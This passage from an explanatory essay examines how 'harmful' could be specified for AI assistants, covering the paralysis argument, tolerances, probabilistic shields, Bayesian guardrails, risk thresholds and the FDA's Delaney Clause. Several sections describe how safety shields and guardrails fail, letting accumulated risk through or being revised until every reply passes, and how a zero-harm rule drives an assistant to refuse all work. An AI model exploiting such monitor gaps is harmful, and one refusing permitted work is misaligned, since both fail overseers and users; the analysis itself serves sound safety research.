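Even with perfect knowledge, a developer might find that no useful assistant meets the requirement. *The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019) directs a related argument at non-consequentialists, who deny that consequences are all that matters morally. Many of them hold that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, and that the reasons against harming people are stronger than the reasons for benefiting them to the same degree.

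The argument combines these principles with the long-term effects of ordinary actions. Driving to the supermarket slightly delays other people, which can change when some of them conceive a child and therefore which child they have. That child then affects others, and over the centuries the drive leads to fatal accidents that would not otherwise have happened. It probably prevents about as many, but on these principles the lives saved do not make up for the deaths caused. MacAskill and Mogensen compare the drive to being paid a dollar to roll magic dice that will either save a life or kill someone. If people should refuse to roll the dice, it seems they should also do as little as possible. MacAskill and Mogensen regard this conclusion as absurd and use it as an objection to the principles.

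A requirement of zero harm leads to paralysis more quickly than MacAskill and Mogensen's argument does. They need to argue that an action's indirect effects matter more than its foreseeable benefits. Benefits don't count under a zero-harm requirement, so one possible death in the distant future is enough to forbid a reply that helps someone plan a trip to the shops.

It also rules out their preferred way of avoiding paralysis. Southan points out in *Summary*, a short guide to their argument, that non-consequentialists can accept some harm for the sake of a disproportionately large benefit, so people can avoid paralysis by working tirelessly to improve the long-term future. An assistant that must do no harm cannot justify its replies this way, however much good they do.

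Refusing to answer may not meet the requirement either. The formal version counts any harm in a run, regardless of who caused it, and a user may fall ill after a refusal. If harm is measured against a baseline of refusal, the assistant can comply by refusing everything, but if the baseline is a competent answer, the assistant may have no permitted action.

### Counting only the harm a system causes

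One reply is to count only harm that the assistant causes. If a user's illness takes its course after a refusal, the assistant has allowed the harm but not caused it. This usually makes refusal acceptable, but ordinary answers can still violate the specification, since the assistant helps to cause their indirect effects.

A developer could exclude harm that depends on someone else's free choice. MacAskill and Mogensen object that an arms trader should refuse to sell weapons to a dictator who will murder civilians with them, even if the dictator would otherwise buy the same weapons from a competitor. For an assistant, this rule would exclude much of the harm developers most want to prevent, because a user who asks how to make a toxic gas chooses freely whether to release it.

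Excluding long and obscure causal chains doesn't work well either. In another of their cases, a magician's box contains a machine with millions of mechanisms that nobody understands. Pressing a button on the box will kill a person in the front row. Anyone who knows this and presses the button does harm, however complicated the machine is.

Doing nothing can also count as doing harm. MacAskill and Mogensen use an example from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in which an earthquake throws you on top of someone who will suffocate unless you move. If you stay still, you seem to do more than allow the death. An assistant that stops responding while it controls an infusion pump could be in a similar position, so a specification cannot treat inaction as harmless in every state.

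Under Bennett's own theory, every refusal might even count as a cause of the particular future that follows, since almost any other action would have led to a different one. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that causing a combination of events does not mean causing each of them. Suppose staying still leads to three events, while every other action leads to exactly two of them, with each pair equally common. Each event then happens after two thirds of the other actions, so none depends specifically on staying still, but the combination of all three does. They admit that this is hard to grasp, and that they are not sure their argument recommends immobility.

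Unruh (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, is more optimistic about the distinction between doing and allowing harm, and argues that it can guide decisions with long-term effects. But a specification would need more than a general defence of the distinction, because the developer has to decide for each path in the model whether the assistant does the harm at the end of it or only allows it.

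### Shortening the list of harms

A developer can also restrict which harms count, for example by excluding those too improbable to foresee. But a single probability limit for all harms ignores how bad each harm is. MacAskill and Mogensen imagine a button that gives you a modest benefit but might kill one person, with a probability just below the limit. You are about to press it when you learn that it might instead kill a million people, with the same probability. That is surely a reason to reconsider, but the limit permits pressing the button in both cases. A sensible limit would have to be lower for worse harms, so the developer would still have to weigh harms.

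*The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021) discusses limiting moral constraints to harms that people intend or use as a means to their goals. Driving to the supermarket would be acceptable under this limit, because nobody intends the distant accidents it leads to. But the limit also removes the constraint against knowingly driving over one person on the way to rescue five, although doing so could still be wrong if the death outweighed the benefits. In a specification for an assistant, a rule with this limit would not cover bad medical advice, which is rarely intended to make people ill.

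Another proposal is to count harm only if it makes someone worse off in expectation. Nobody can tell whether a drive to the supermarket will eventually help or hurt any particular stranger, so the drive leaves everyone's prospects at least as good as before. MacAskill and Mogensen reject this proposal with the example of an ambulance whose on-board AI will run over a pedestrian when that is the only way to save a greater number of patients. Suppose that in a town of 10,000 people, each equally likely to be a patient or a pedestrian, the ambulance saves five people a year and kills one. Each resident's annual risk of death falls by 4 in 10,000, but MacAskill and Mogensen still think it would be wrong for the town to use the ambulance. Whether or not they are right, the proposal gives up the any-harm reading, because the requirement would be met even though the ambulance kills someone every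 year.

The most practical restriction is a short list of concrete outcomes within a limited period, such as "the pump never delivers more than 5 millilitres in an hour". A developer can often prove that a system meets a requirement like this, and distant traffic accidents don't affect it. But the list has to leave out most minor and indirect harms, and someone has to decide which harms are serious enough to include. The standard for that decision depends on context, even though the requirement is exact for the harms on the list.

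### Adding a tolerance

The developer can also keep the requirement of zero harm and add a tolerance, τ, so that the system passes if h(x) ≤ τ. A δ-complete solver then looks for an input with h(x) > τ, which it weakens to h(x) > τ − δ. If h is zero for every input and δ is no larger than τ, no input meets the weakened condition, so the solver must return "unsat". Tests also become more useful. If the specification permits harm with a probability of up to 3 in 10,000, 10,000 harmless tests are enough to show compliance with 95% confidence.

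A small tolerance does not solve the problem of paralysis. The indirect harms in MacAskill and Mogensen's argument include deaths that are close to certain over a long enough future. A tolerance large enough to permit them would also permit an assistant to kill people directly. The developer has to exclude those harms another way, such as by limiting the period the model covers.

Measurement error is the natural reason to allow a tolerance. If a study can be wrong by up to e in either direction, a harmless reply may appear to do harm of up to e, and a tolerance of e prevents that reply from failing. In the table, three invented studies measure replies A, B and C, whose true harms are 0, 0.1 and 2 days of illness per 10,000 users.

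| Largest possible error | Tolerance | Result for A | Result for B | Result for C | Replies that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.5 | none |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.8 | C |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 2.01 | B and C |

The replies do the same harm in every row, and the requirement is always zero harm. As the studies become more precise, the tolerance shrinks, and they can detect real harms that were indistinguishable from errors in the less precise studies. Passing the least precise study is weak evidence that a reply is harmless, because its result of 2.5 days for reply C is compatible with any true harm up to 5.5 days.

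A tolerance that always equals the measurement error would reward careless measurement, because a developer could get a bad reply approved by running a poor study. The specification should therefore set a minimum precision and raise it when better methods become available. Once studies can detect a harm of 0.02 days, measurement error no longer justifies a tolerance of 3 days, and a developer who keeps that tolerance has to defend it as a contextual standard.

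## Specifications with a contextual standard

On the contextual reading, a reply x is harmful if

h(x) ≥ θ(c)

where θ(c) is the standard in context c. Haruta, Mineshima and Bekki (2019), in *A CCG-based Compositional Semantics and Inference System for Comparatives*, use similar notation in a program that draws inferences from sentences. They write θ_F(A) for the threshold of an adjective F given a comparison class A, so "Mickey is a small animal" compares Mickey's size with θ_small(animal). When a sentence names no class, the program uses the set of all things. That default would be a poor one for a rule about harm, because it would compare a reply with earthquakes as well as with other replies.

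A developer who writes this kind of specification has to supply five things:

- A harm measure whose numbers support the arithmetic in the rule. An average, for example, takes more than a ranking.
- A comparison class, such as the replies that pharmacists give to the same questions.
- A rule that turns the class into θ, such as taking the average.
- The features of the context that affect θ, which the checker must be able to observe.
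- A procedure for revising any of these.

The fourth item is easy to overlook. Suppose θ is again 1 day of illness in a hospital ward and 10 days elsewhere. An assistant that receives only text can't see how frail a user is, so the specification has to refer to something the assistant does receive, such as whether the request comes from a hospital account. The specification also needs a default standard for when that information is missing. If it relaxes the standard for users who say they are doctors, anyone can get the relaxed standard by claiming to be a doctor.

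### Solving the Markov chain

The any-harm requirement only asked whether the chain for the health-advice assistant contained a path to harm. A numerical limit requires the total probability of harm. At each step the assistant causes harm with probability 0.0001 and continues working with probability 0.0999. Let p be the probability that it ever causes harm. Either it does so at the first step, or it continues and is in the same position as before:

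p = 0.0001 + 0.0999p, so p = 0.0001 / 0.9001 ≈ 0.00011

The assistant therefore meets a limit of 0.001 and narrowly exceeds a limit of 0.0001.

The graph check gave the same answer whatever the probabilities were, as long as none of them was zero. This check depends on their values:

| Version of the assistant | Harm at each step | Continue at each step | p | Limit of 0.001 | Limit of 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
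| original | 0.0001 | 0.0999 | 0.00011 | meets it | exceeds it |
| slightly fewer harmful moves | 0.00008 | 0.0999 | 0.00009 | meets it | meets it |
| longer conversations | 0.0001 | 0.95 | 0.002 | exceeds it | exceeds it |

A developer who estimates the chance of harm at each step as 0.00008 when it is 0.0001 will wrongly conclude that the assistant meets the stricter limit. This mistake is easy to make because 100,000 observed steps produce an average of 8 harmful moves at the lower rate and 10 at the higher, and chance could reverse their order. The third row has the original rate of harm per step, but its conversations are so much longer that the total is 18 times as high.

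The specification must therefore state how to treat uncertain estimates. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes two tests. One requires the average estimate to be below the threshold, and the other requires the upper end of the confidence interval to be below it. If the threshold is 0.001 and a developer estimates p at 0.0007, with an interval from 0.0003 to 0.0015, the assistant passes the first test and fails the second. The second test gives developers a reason to measure carefully, because more data usually narrows the interval. A tolerance that always equals the measurement error gives them a reason to measure less carefully, because a larger error increases the tolerance.

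### A fixed limit or one set by the alternatives

The chain involves no choices, but many systems choose between actions. Suppose an agent has three available actions, whose probabilities of harm are 0.20, 0.25 and 0.60. A fixed limit of 0.05 blocks all three. A rule that allows up to twice the lowest available risk sets the limit at 0.40, so it permits the first two actions and blocks the third.

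The second rule comes from work on shields, which are programs that check an agent's actions and block those that are too risky. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, use them for agents that learn by trial and error. An earlier version of the work, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), permits an action a if

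δ · risk(a) ≤ lowest risk

Here δ is a number from 0 to 1, not the numerical error of a solver. At δ = 1 the shield permits only the safest actions, and at δ = 0 it blocks nothing. "Up to twice the lowest risk" corresponds to δ = 0.5. The left-hand sides for the three actions are then 0.10, 0.125 and 0.30, and only the first two are at most 0.20. Jansen and colleagues also consider a fixed limit, but point out that it can leave an agent with no permitted action. The relative rule always permits at least the safest one.

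They tested their shield on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts chase it. In a small maze with one ghost, the learning agent won 4% of its games without the shield and 84% with it. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, it won none either way. The shield calculated risks only ten steps ahead, too few to keep the agent from being surrounded. It also relied on a model of how ghosts move, and an error in that model would carry over to the calculated risks.

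A relative limit can be very strict or very lenient, depending on the available actions. If one of them has no risk, the rule permits only actions without risk. An assistant that can refuse at zero risk must therefore meet the any-harm requirement, even though nobody wrote it down. If the lowest risk is one in a million, the rule blocks an action with a risk of three in a million, although it permitted a risk of 0.25 when the alternatives were worse.

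Jansen and colleagues also propose weakening the shield whenever the agent stops making progress, and restoring it once progress resumes. This is sensible in Pac-Man, but in a health-advice assistant it would raise the standard for "harmful" whenever the assistant has trouble being useful.

### Small risks at every step

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) shows that a relative rule does not keep the total risk below any fixed limit. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a Markov chain in which an agent also chooses actions.) In one example, an agent makes two choices and then faces an unavoidable 10% risk of harm. At each choice, it can accept or avoid an additional 10% risk.

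The lowest risk is 0.10 throughout. Accepting one additional risk raises the total to 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, which is less than twice the lowest, so the rule permits it. At the second choice, the remaining risk is again 0.10 at best and 0.19 with the additional risk, so the rule permits the second additional risk too. An agent that accepts both has a total risk of 1 − 0.9³, or about 0.27. With ten such choices, the rule would permit the agent to accept every additional risk, for a total of about 0.69.

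A shield could instead keep track of the whole run, but Heck and colleagues prove that this can't fully solve the problem. In a variant of their proof, a coin toss sends a patient to one of two hospital wards, and in each ward the agent can give either a safe treatment or one certain to do harm. The limit on the probability of harm is 0.5. An agent that would give the harmful treatment in only one ward meets the limit, but an agent that would give it in both harms every patient.

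Suppose the patient arrives in the first ward and the agent chooses the harmful treatment. The shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the second ward. If it blocks the treatment, it interferes with an agent that may have met the limit. If it allows the treatment in both wards, harm becomes certain. Heck and colleagues show that such cases exist for every limit strictly between 0 and 1. For a limit of 0, however, a shield can guarantee safety and still allow every agent that meets the requirement. The any-harm reading has an advantage here because a shield can evaluate each action without information about what the agent would have done elsewhere.

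When the limit on risk is above zero, the developer has to decide which error to accept. Heck and colleagues describe an optimistic shield, which assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible elsewhere, and a pessimistic one, which assumes the worst. The optimistic shield never blocks an agent that meets the limit, but it lets some others exceed it. The pessimistic shield guarantees the limit, but in their experiments it permitted only the same actions as a shield for zero harm, even though the limit allowed some risk.

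### When the comparison class changes

Jansen and colleagues compare an action with the other actions available at that moment. A developer could also compare a reply's harm with the average harm of a list of replies. The five health-advice replies cause 0, 0.1, 2, 30 and 900 days of illness, an average of 186.4. Reply D, which causes 30 days, does not count as harmful by this standard. If the developer removes E because it is so dangerous, the average falls to about 8 and D becomes harmful, although D has not changed.

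A developer who keeps removing harmful replies and recalculating the average will never finish:

| Replies in the class | Average | Harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | 186.4 | E |
| A, B, C, D | 8.0 | D |
| A, B, C | 0.7 | C |
| A, B | 0.05 | B |
| A | 0 | A |

The most harmful reply in a class can't be below the class's average, so under this rule at least one reply always counts as harmful. In the last row, a reply counts as harmful even though it does no harm. If the rule required the harm to exceed the average, A would no longer count as harmful, but the other rows would stay the same. Raters in experiments also became stricter when clear cases grew rare, but here the formula causes the shift, so an instruction to be consistent wouldn't prevent it.

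The class can also make the standard too lenient. Adding a reply that causes 5,000 days of illness raises the average to 989, and even E passes. The median, the value in the middle of the class, is less sensitive to extreme replies. But with the median as the standard, about half of the replies would count as harmful however much they all improved.

The simplest protection is to freeze the class. The specification then refers to a list with a date and a version number, so adding or removing assistant replies does not change θ. It should also name who may change the list and require them to record the reason, the old and new values of θ, and the past verdicts that would now be different. A team whose product is about to fail should not be able to add a terrible reply to the list on its own. However, a frozen list can become outdated, and a list of remedies from ten years ago may make a bad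 remedy look acceptable. Regular reviews can correct this if people know when the next one is due.

The reviews should not happen during a test. Heck and colleagues prove a similar point about shields that change during a run. Suppose the shield in the two wards starts by blocking both harmful treatments, but permits one as soon as the agent proposes it, provided that the updated shield still guarantees the limit. The shield starts from the same initial state for each patient, so it permits the harmful treatment in whichever ward the coin selects. Each updated shield is safe on its own, yet every patient receives the harmful treatment. Heck and colleagues avoid this by updating the shield only between runs. Similarly, an evaluator who could revise the comparison class after seeing each reply might give every reply a class in which it passes.

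The standard can also drift because of other developers' releases. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) criticises the inconsistent use of "marginal risk", the risk a system adds to what already exists. If that baseline includes competitors' latest systems, every risky release makes the next one easier to justify. Suppose a rule allows each new assistant to be 10% riskier than the one before. After ten releases, the risk could be 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times the original, even if every developer followed the rule.

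### The zone between harmless and harmful

With a standard of 10 days, replies B and C are neither harmful nor harmless. The specification "give harmless replies and refuse to give harmful ones" therefore doesn't cover them, and an assistant complies whether it gives or withholds reply C. Two developers' assistants could both pass the check while treating most ordinary questions differently.

The developer has to state the required action for this zone:

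| Reply | h | Status | Lenient rule | Intermediate rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | harmless | give | give | give |
| B | 0.1 | neither | give | give with a warning | refuse |
| C | 2 | neither | give | give with a warning | refuse |
| D | 30 | harmful | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| E | 900 | harmful | refuse | refuse | refuse |

Under the strict rule, the assistant gives only replies with zero harm. The standard of 10 then doesn't affect its replies, and the specification amounts to the any-harm requirement. The choice of action in the middle zone can therefore matter more than the choice of standard.

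A reply can also be hard to classify because nobody knows how much harm it does. If studies put its harm somewhere between 4 and 30 days, better studies could show whether it is harmful. They wouldn't help with reply C, whose harm is known to be 2. The specification should treat the two cases differently, for example by requiring more tests for an uncertain reply and a warning for C.

### Kennedy's rule in a proof assistant

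The online library Linglib encodes Kennedy's rule in Lean, a proof assistant. Users write definitions and theorems in a formal language, and Lean checks every step of each proof. These checks may not give a developer the verified account of where the standard for "harmful" lies that a specification needs.

The central step in *Kennedy's Measure Function Approach* is a function that takes the type of a scale and returns the type of its standard. The function is a definition, with one line for each of the four types of scale. Nothing in it derives Interpretive Economy from facts about speakers. Linglib's *Degree Semantics* adds results such as these:

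- An adjective with an open scale needs information about its context, and one with a closed scale does not.
- If a degree exceeds a high threshold, it also exceeds every lower one.

The second result is useful for a specification because a developer who raises the limit doesn't have to retest replies that already passed. If all of an assistant's replies stay within a limit of 1 day, they will also stay within a limit of 10 days.

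Lean can verify that these conclusions follow from the definitions, but not that the definitions fit English. The standard that the code returns for "harmful" depends on which type of scale the user enters, and the user chooses that type based on the same linguistic evidence as before. Unlike Kennedy's theory, the code doesn't use context to determine which end of a fully closed scale is the standard.

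Whether the definition uses > or ≥ matters when the standard is zero. Linglib's documentation describes the positive form as true when the degree "exceeds" the standard, but gives Kennedy's condition with ≥. If the standard is 10, the two versions disagree only about replies that cause exactly 10 days of illness, but if it is 0, the version with ≥ makes every reply harmful, including A. A developer who copied that formula and set θ to 0 would have a test that the assistant could never pass.

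For calculations, Linglib can also represent degrees as whole numbers up to a chosen maximum. If one unit is a day of illness, reply B's harm of 0.1 must be rounded to 0 or 1. Rounding down makes B count as harmless, and rounding up makes it count as ten times as harmful as it is. A smaller unit would solve the problem for B, but whatever the unit, some smaller harm would have the same problem.

### A guardrail that needs a threshold

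The checks so far assumed one model of the world. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail for cases where several models, or "theories", fit the data. Before the agent acts, the guardrail estimates an upper bound on the probability of harm and rejects the action if the bound exceeds a chosen threshold.

In this invented example with three theories, the second column shows the probability of each theory given the data, and the third shows the probability of harm if that theory is true.

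| Theory | Probability of the theory | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.001 | 0.0006 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The sum of the products, about 0.027, is the ordinary average estimate. Bengio and colleagues instead select the theory with the largest product, theory 3, and use its probability of harm, 0.20, as the cautious estimate. With a rejection threshold of 0.05, the action would be allowed under the average estimate but rejected under the cautious one. With a threshold of 0.30, it would be allowed under both.

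They prove that, once there is enough data, the true probability of harm is no higher than this cautious estimate. The proof assumes that the true theory is among the candidates and that the observations are independent and come from an unchanging source. They don't establish how much data is enough.

A second result allows the source to change over time. The guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable, then divides each theory's probability by the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. In the example, this gives 1, 0.33 and 0.10. The guardrail keeps the theories that score at least α, a number the developer chooses, and uses the highest probability of harm among them. If α is 0.2, it drops theory 3 and estimates the probability of harm at 0.02, which is below the threshold of 0.05, so it allows the action. But the guarantee holds with 95% confidence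 only if α is less than 0.05 times the initial probability of the true theory. If each theory started at one third, α must be below about 0.017. The guardrail then keeps theory 3 and rejects the action.

Bengio and colleagues tested several guardrails in a simulated game. An agent repeatedly chose one of ten options with uncertain rewards, and the game ended in an explosion if a reward was too high. One guardrail, included for comparison, had access to the true theory, but even it allowed frequent explosions when the rejection threshold was set too high, at 0.1. A game could last 25 rounds, and if every action had a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. The most cautious guardrails rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward.

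The game stopped when a guardrail rejected all ten options. A patient who needs advice may be worse off if the assistant stops, so a specification would have to include a fallback. The open problems listed by Bengio and colleagues also include limiting how far a cautious guardrail overestimates harm.

Harm is a yes-or-no event in this proposal, and the developer can choose its definition. The developer must therefore set two standards, one for how much harm counts as the event and another for how probable the event may be. These can follow different readings. A developer could count any illness as harm but accept a probability of illness of up to 0.001. "Zero tolerance for harm" might describe the first standard even if the second is quite lenient.

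*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) later proposed a system that withholds an answer if giving it would raise the odds of harm too far above what they would be if the system abstained. The odds are the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm, and the proposal uses their logarithms. Suppose the odds may at most double, and abstaining carries a 0.20 probability of harm, which is odds of 0.25. An answer with a 0.25 probability of harm has odds of 0.33 and passes, while one with a 0.60 probability has odds of 1.5 and fails. If abstaining carries a 0.60 probability of harm, as it might in an emergency, both answers pass.

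The safety proof concerns a second limit, on the harm from the system as a whole. Under the proof's assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that exceeds this limit. But the limit is an input to the proof, so someone has to choose its value.

### Choosing the number

Other industries have made such choices. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* recommends setting the criteria for acceptable risk before assessing the risk, and cites aviation, where failures that would prevent a plane from continuing its flight and landing safely should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. If the health-advice assistant has a million conversations a day, one in a billion per conversation would mean about one harmful conversation every three years. The chain's probability of 0.00011 would mean about 111 a day. But the aviation figure can't simply be transferred,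 because a crash can kill hundreds of people, most harmful replies would do far less harm, and a conversation is not equivalent to an hour of flight.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose comparing AI systems by the harm they can be expected to add. For each way of causing harm, they multiply three quantities:

expected harm = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

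Anterola and colleagues calculate the expected harm with and without AI and take the difference. In an invented case, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year without AI, 2% succeed, and each success causes 1 million dollars of harm, for a total of 20 million. With AI, they make 1,500 attempts and 3% succeed, which raises the total to 45 million. The AI system therefore adds 25 million dollars of harm if it is available to the public. Anterola and colleagues multiply the added harm by a factor for the conditions of release, which is below 1 for restricted access and can be above 1 if anyone can download and modify the model. If the factor for restricted access is 0.2, the added harm falls to 5 million. A limit of 10 million would then permit restricted access but not public access.

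The method makes different systems comparable, but its inputs are uncertain. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of 500 billion dollars a year for the global cost of cybercrime, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 billion to 1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only 16.6 billion. If a developer set the limit at 1% of existing harm, the limit would be 5 billion dollars using the first figure and 166 million using the second. Anterola and colleagues say their values for attack volumes and success rates are illustrative, and they find the evidence on biological weapons too limited to support a number.

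For AI systems that automate AI research, the test is instead whether a model breaks the trend in AI progress, which makes earlier models the comparison class. If each unusually fast advance becomes part of the trend, the next one has to be even faster to stand out, so this class would also need to be frozen.

Once someone has chosen an acceptable rate of harm, a statistical method can turn it into a cut-off. *CORA* (2026) does this for AI agents that operate mobile apps. The system gives each proposed action a risk score and carries out only those at or below a cut-off. To find the cut-off, it uses n past actions that have labels for whether they were harmful. If k of the harmful ones would have been carried out, the cut-off is acceptable when

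(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ the chosen rate

The system uses the highest cut-off that satisfies this. With 999 past actions and a chosen rate of 1%, k can be at most 9. With only 50 past actions, even k = 0 gives about 2%, so no cut-off qualifies and the agent is not allowed to act on its own. The guarantee holds on average, and only if future actions resemble the past ones.

*CORA* explains the guarantee to mean that at most 1% of "autonomous actions" are harmful. The formula, however, measures harmful actions as a share of all the actions the agent proposes, including those the system blocks. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, the system blocks 900 of them, and 10 of the remaining 100 do harm. The harmful actions are 1% of those proposed, which meets the guarantee, but 10% of those carried out. A specification with a 1% limit therefore also needs to define which actions count toward the total.

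## Which reading laws and AI developers' rules adopt

Legislatures and courts have had to choose between the two readings, and some of their choices have caused visible problems. US food law bans a dye if it causes any cancer in people or animals, while US workplace law covers only significant risks. The European Union's AI Act, which binds AI developers who offer their systems there, prohibits manipulative techniques only if they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. These laws are weak evidence of what "harmful" means in everyday English, because a legislature can set the threshold wherever it likes, but they are better evidence of the effects of choosing a particular threshold.

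### Two dyes and a ban with no lower limit

A manufacturer may use a dye in food, drugs or cosmetics in the United States only if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has listed it as safe for that use. For most dangers, the FDA weighs several factors, including how much of the dye people take in and whether its effects add up. But under the Delaney Clause, which Congress applied to dyes in 1960, the FDA must refuse to list any dye that it finds "to induce cancer in man or animal". This tests for a hazard in IARC's sense, since a dye fails if it causes cancer at one dose in one species.

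In 1986 the FDA nevertheless listed two dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, for external use in cosmetics. It had found that both caused cancer in laboratory animals, but a panel of government scientists estimated that the risk to users was tiny. Judge Williams (1987), in *Public Citizen v. Young*, set the panel's worst-case figures beside some everyday risks that the cosmetics industry had supplied:

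| Source of the risk | Lifetime risk of cancer | Multiple of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Orange No. 17 | 1 in 19 billion | 1/19,000 |
| Red No. 19 | 1 in 9 million | 1/9 |
| one peanut every 250 days, with the permitted level of mould toxins | 1 in a million | 1 |
| 1,000 minutes a year in Denver instead of Washington | 1 in a million | 1 |
| smoking, for the average male smoker | more than 1 in 5 | more than 200,000 |

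The FDA proposed to exempt any lifetime risk below one in a million, relying on *de minimis*, the old legal principle that the law does not concern itself with trifles. Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued. The appeals court agreed that the risks were trivial but held, "with some reluctance", that the clause had no exception for them.

Whether these risks are trivial depends partly on whether one considers a single user or the whole population. If all of the roughly 240 million Americans at the time had faced the worst-case risk from Red No. 19, it would have caused about 27 cases of cancer. The same calculation for Orange No. 17 gives about 0.01 cases.

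The court relied mainly on the law's structure and history rather than the size of the risk. The section next to the clause requires the FDA to weigh several factors, so Congress knew how to grant discretion and withheld it for cancer. The committee that drafted the clause had also relied on the health secretary, Arthur Flemming, who testified that nobody could say what dose of a carcinogen was safe. The FDA replied that it wasn't claiming to know a harmless dose, only that the risk from these dyes was negligible. Williams thought this weakened its case, because if Congress had forbidden doses that might be harmless, it had surely forbidden doses with a small but real risk.

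The FDA also tried to read a threshold into the verb "induce". According to a U.S. Department of Justice brief, the agency argued that a substance with only a trivial risk in animals does not "induce" cancer in them. The court saw this as the same question in a new form. If it had accepted the argument, the clause would have kept its absolute wording while the FDA decided how much risk counted as inducing cancer, just as a ban on "any manipulation" leaves the threshold to the definition of manipulation.

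Even so, someone has to decide what the ban applies to. In an earlier case, another appeals court allowed the FDA to list Green No. 5, which contained traces of an impurity that causes cancer in animals. The clause applies to the dye as a whole, and tests of the whole dye had not shown that it caused cancer. A ban on harmful replies could similarly miss one bad sentence in a long reply if testers measure only the reply's overall effect.

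### When a strict ban is affordable

A ban of this kind can make people less safe. Williams imagined a manufacturer replacing a banned dye that has a one in 20 million risk of causing cancer with a dye that doesn't cause cancer but has a one in 10 million risk of other toxic effects. Among 100 million users, the replacement would harm about ten people and the original about five. The law permits the replacement because the ban covers only dyes that cause cancer. As far as the court could tell, nobody had told Congress that the ban could have this effect.

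Congress may still have thought the ban worthwhile. James Delaney, the congressman the clause is named after, said that dyes had "no value at all, except so-called eye appeal". If a product is dispensable, people lose little from a ban even if the product turns out to be safe. The industry warned that scientists had since linked vitamins C and D, calcium and protein to cancer in animals, and that an equally rigid clause for food additives could deprive Americans of a healthy diet. The court answered that the law on food additives exempts substances that experts generally recognise as safe, and that Congress could change the law if the results were absurd.

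The same consideration applies to an AI assistant. A developer could remove a playful tone at the first sign of harm, and users would lose very little. Medical advice is more like the vitamins, because people who can't get it may be worse off than people who get slightly imperfect advice.

The ban also covers more substances as science improves. The industry counted four known human carcinogens in 1958 and 37 in 1978, by which time researchers had found more than 500 substances that caused cancer in animals. Most of these substances were presumably no more dangerous in 1978 than twenty years earlier. A related rule concerns residues of cancer-causing drugs in meat. The US Justice Department's *Memorandum Opinion for the Assistant Administrator and General Counsel* (1995) concluded that the FDA may not declare that meat contains "no residue" when a test has detected some, even if the amount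 poses no significant risk. "No residue" is thus a maximum standard, like "harmless", and meat that passed an earlier test can fail a more sensitive one.

### Red No. 3

The clause's most prominent recent effect came in January 2025, when the FDA withdrew permission to use Red No. 3 in food and in drugs that people swallow. This synthetic dye gives sweets, cakes and icing a cherry-red colour. Two long studies had found thyroid tumours in male rats that ate large amounts of it.

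The FDA doesn't think the dye endangers people. In its Federal Register order (2025), it attributes the tumours to a hormonal mechanism specific to rats and notes that the dye did not cause cancer in female rats, mice, gerbils or dogs. It estimates that people consume at most 0.25 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. An international expert committee considers 24 times that amount, 6 milligrams, acceptable. In a public announcement, the FDA (2025) wrote that claims of a risk to people "are not supported by the available scientific information".

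The FDA had to act anyway. During the public consultation, commenters argued that the tumours in male rats were not enough evidence to invoke the clause, and that the FDA had to consider alternatives to a ban. It answered each time that the law required a ban. Under the clause, a positive result in one sex of one species is enough, however many negative results there are elsewhere. Manufacturers have until 15 January 2027 to remove the dye from food and until 18 January 2028 to remove it from drugs.

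The decision also shows that a verdict under this kind of rule gives the public little information about the size of the risk. The law now classes Red No. 3 as "unsafe", just as it would a dye that caused cancer in one in ten users.

The rule was also slow to take effect, even though it left the FDA no discretion. The FDA had concluded by 1990 that Red No. 3 caused cancer in rats, and it ended the dye's use in cosmetics, including lipstick, that year. American shops could still sell sweets containing the dye for decades, because its approval for food was separate and permanent, and the FDA left that approval in place until campaigners filed a petition in 2022.

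The result would have been different under the FDA's ordinary test for dyes, which requires "a reasonable certainty of no harm". The agency found that Red No. 3 meets that test. The phrase combines the two readings. "No harm" sets the permitted amount of harm at zero, but "reasonable certainty" allows a small chance that the FDA is wrong, and how small is a matter of judgement. Williams noted that nobody believed the law required zero risk from dyes that do not cause cancer, since hardly any dye would then pass.

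In a law review article, Shaheen expects manufacturers to challenge the order and argue again for an exception for minimal risks. The article points to *Loper Bright*, the 2024 decision in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws. That decision may not help the manufacturers. In 1987 an appeals court refused to defer to the FDA because it considered Congress's intention clear, and a second appeals court reached the same conclusion about pesticides in food in 1992. A manufacturer would have to persuade judges that both courts misread the law.

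### "Safe" in the workplace

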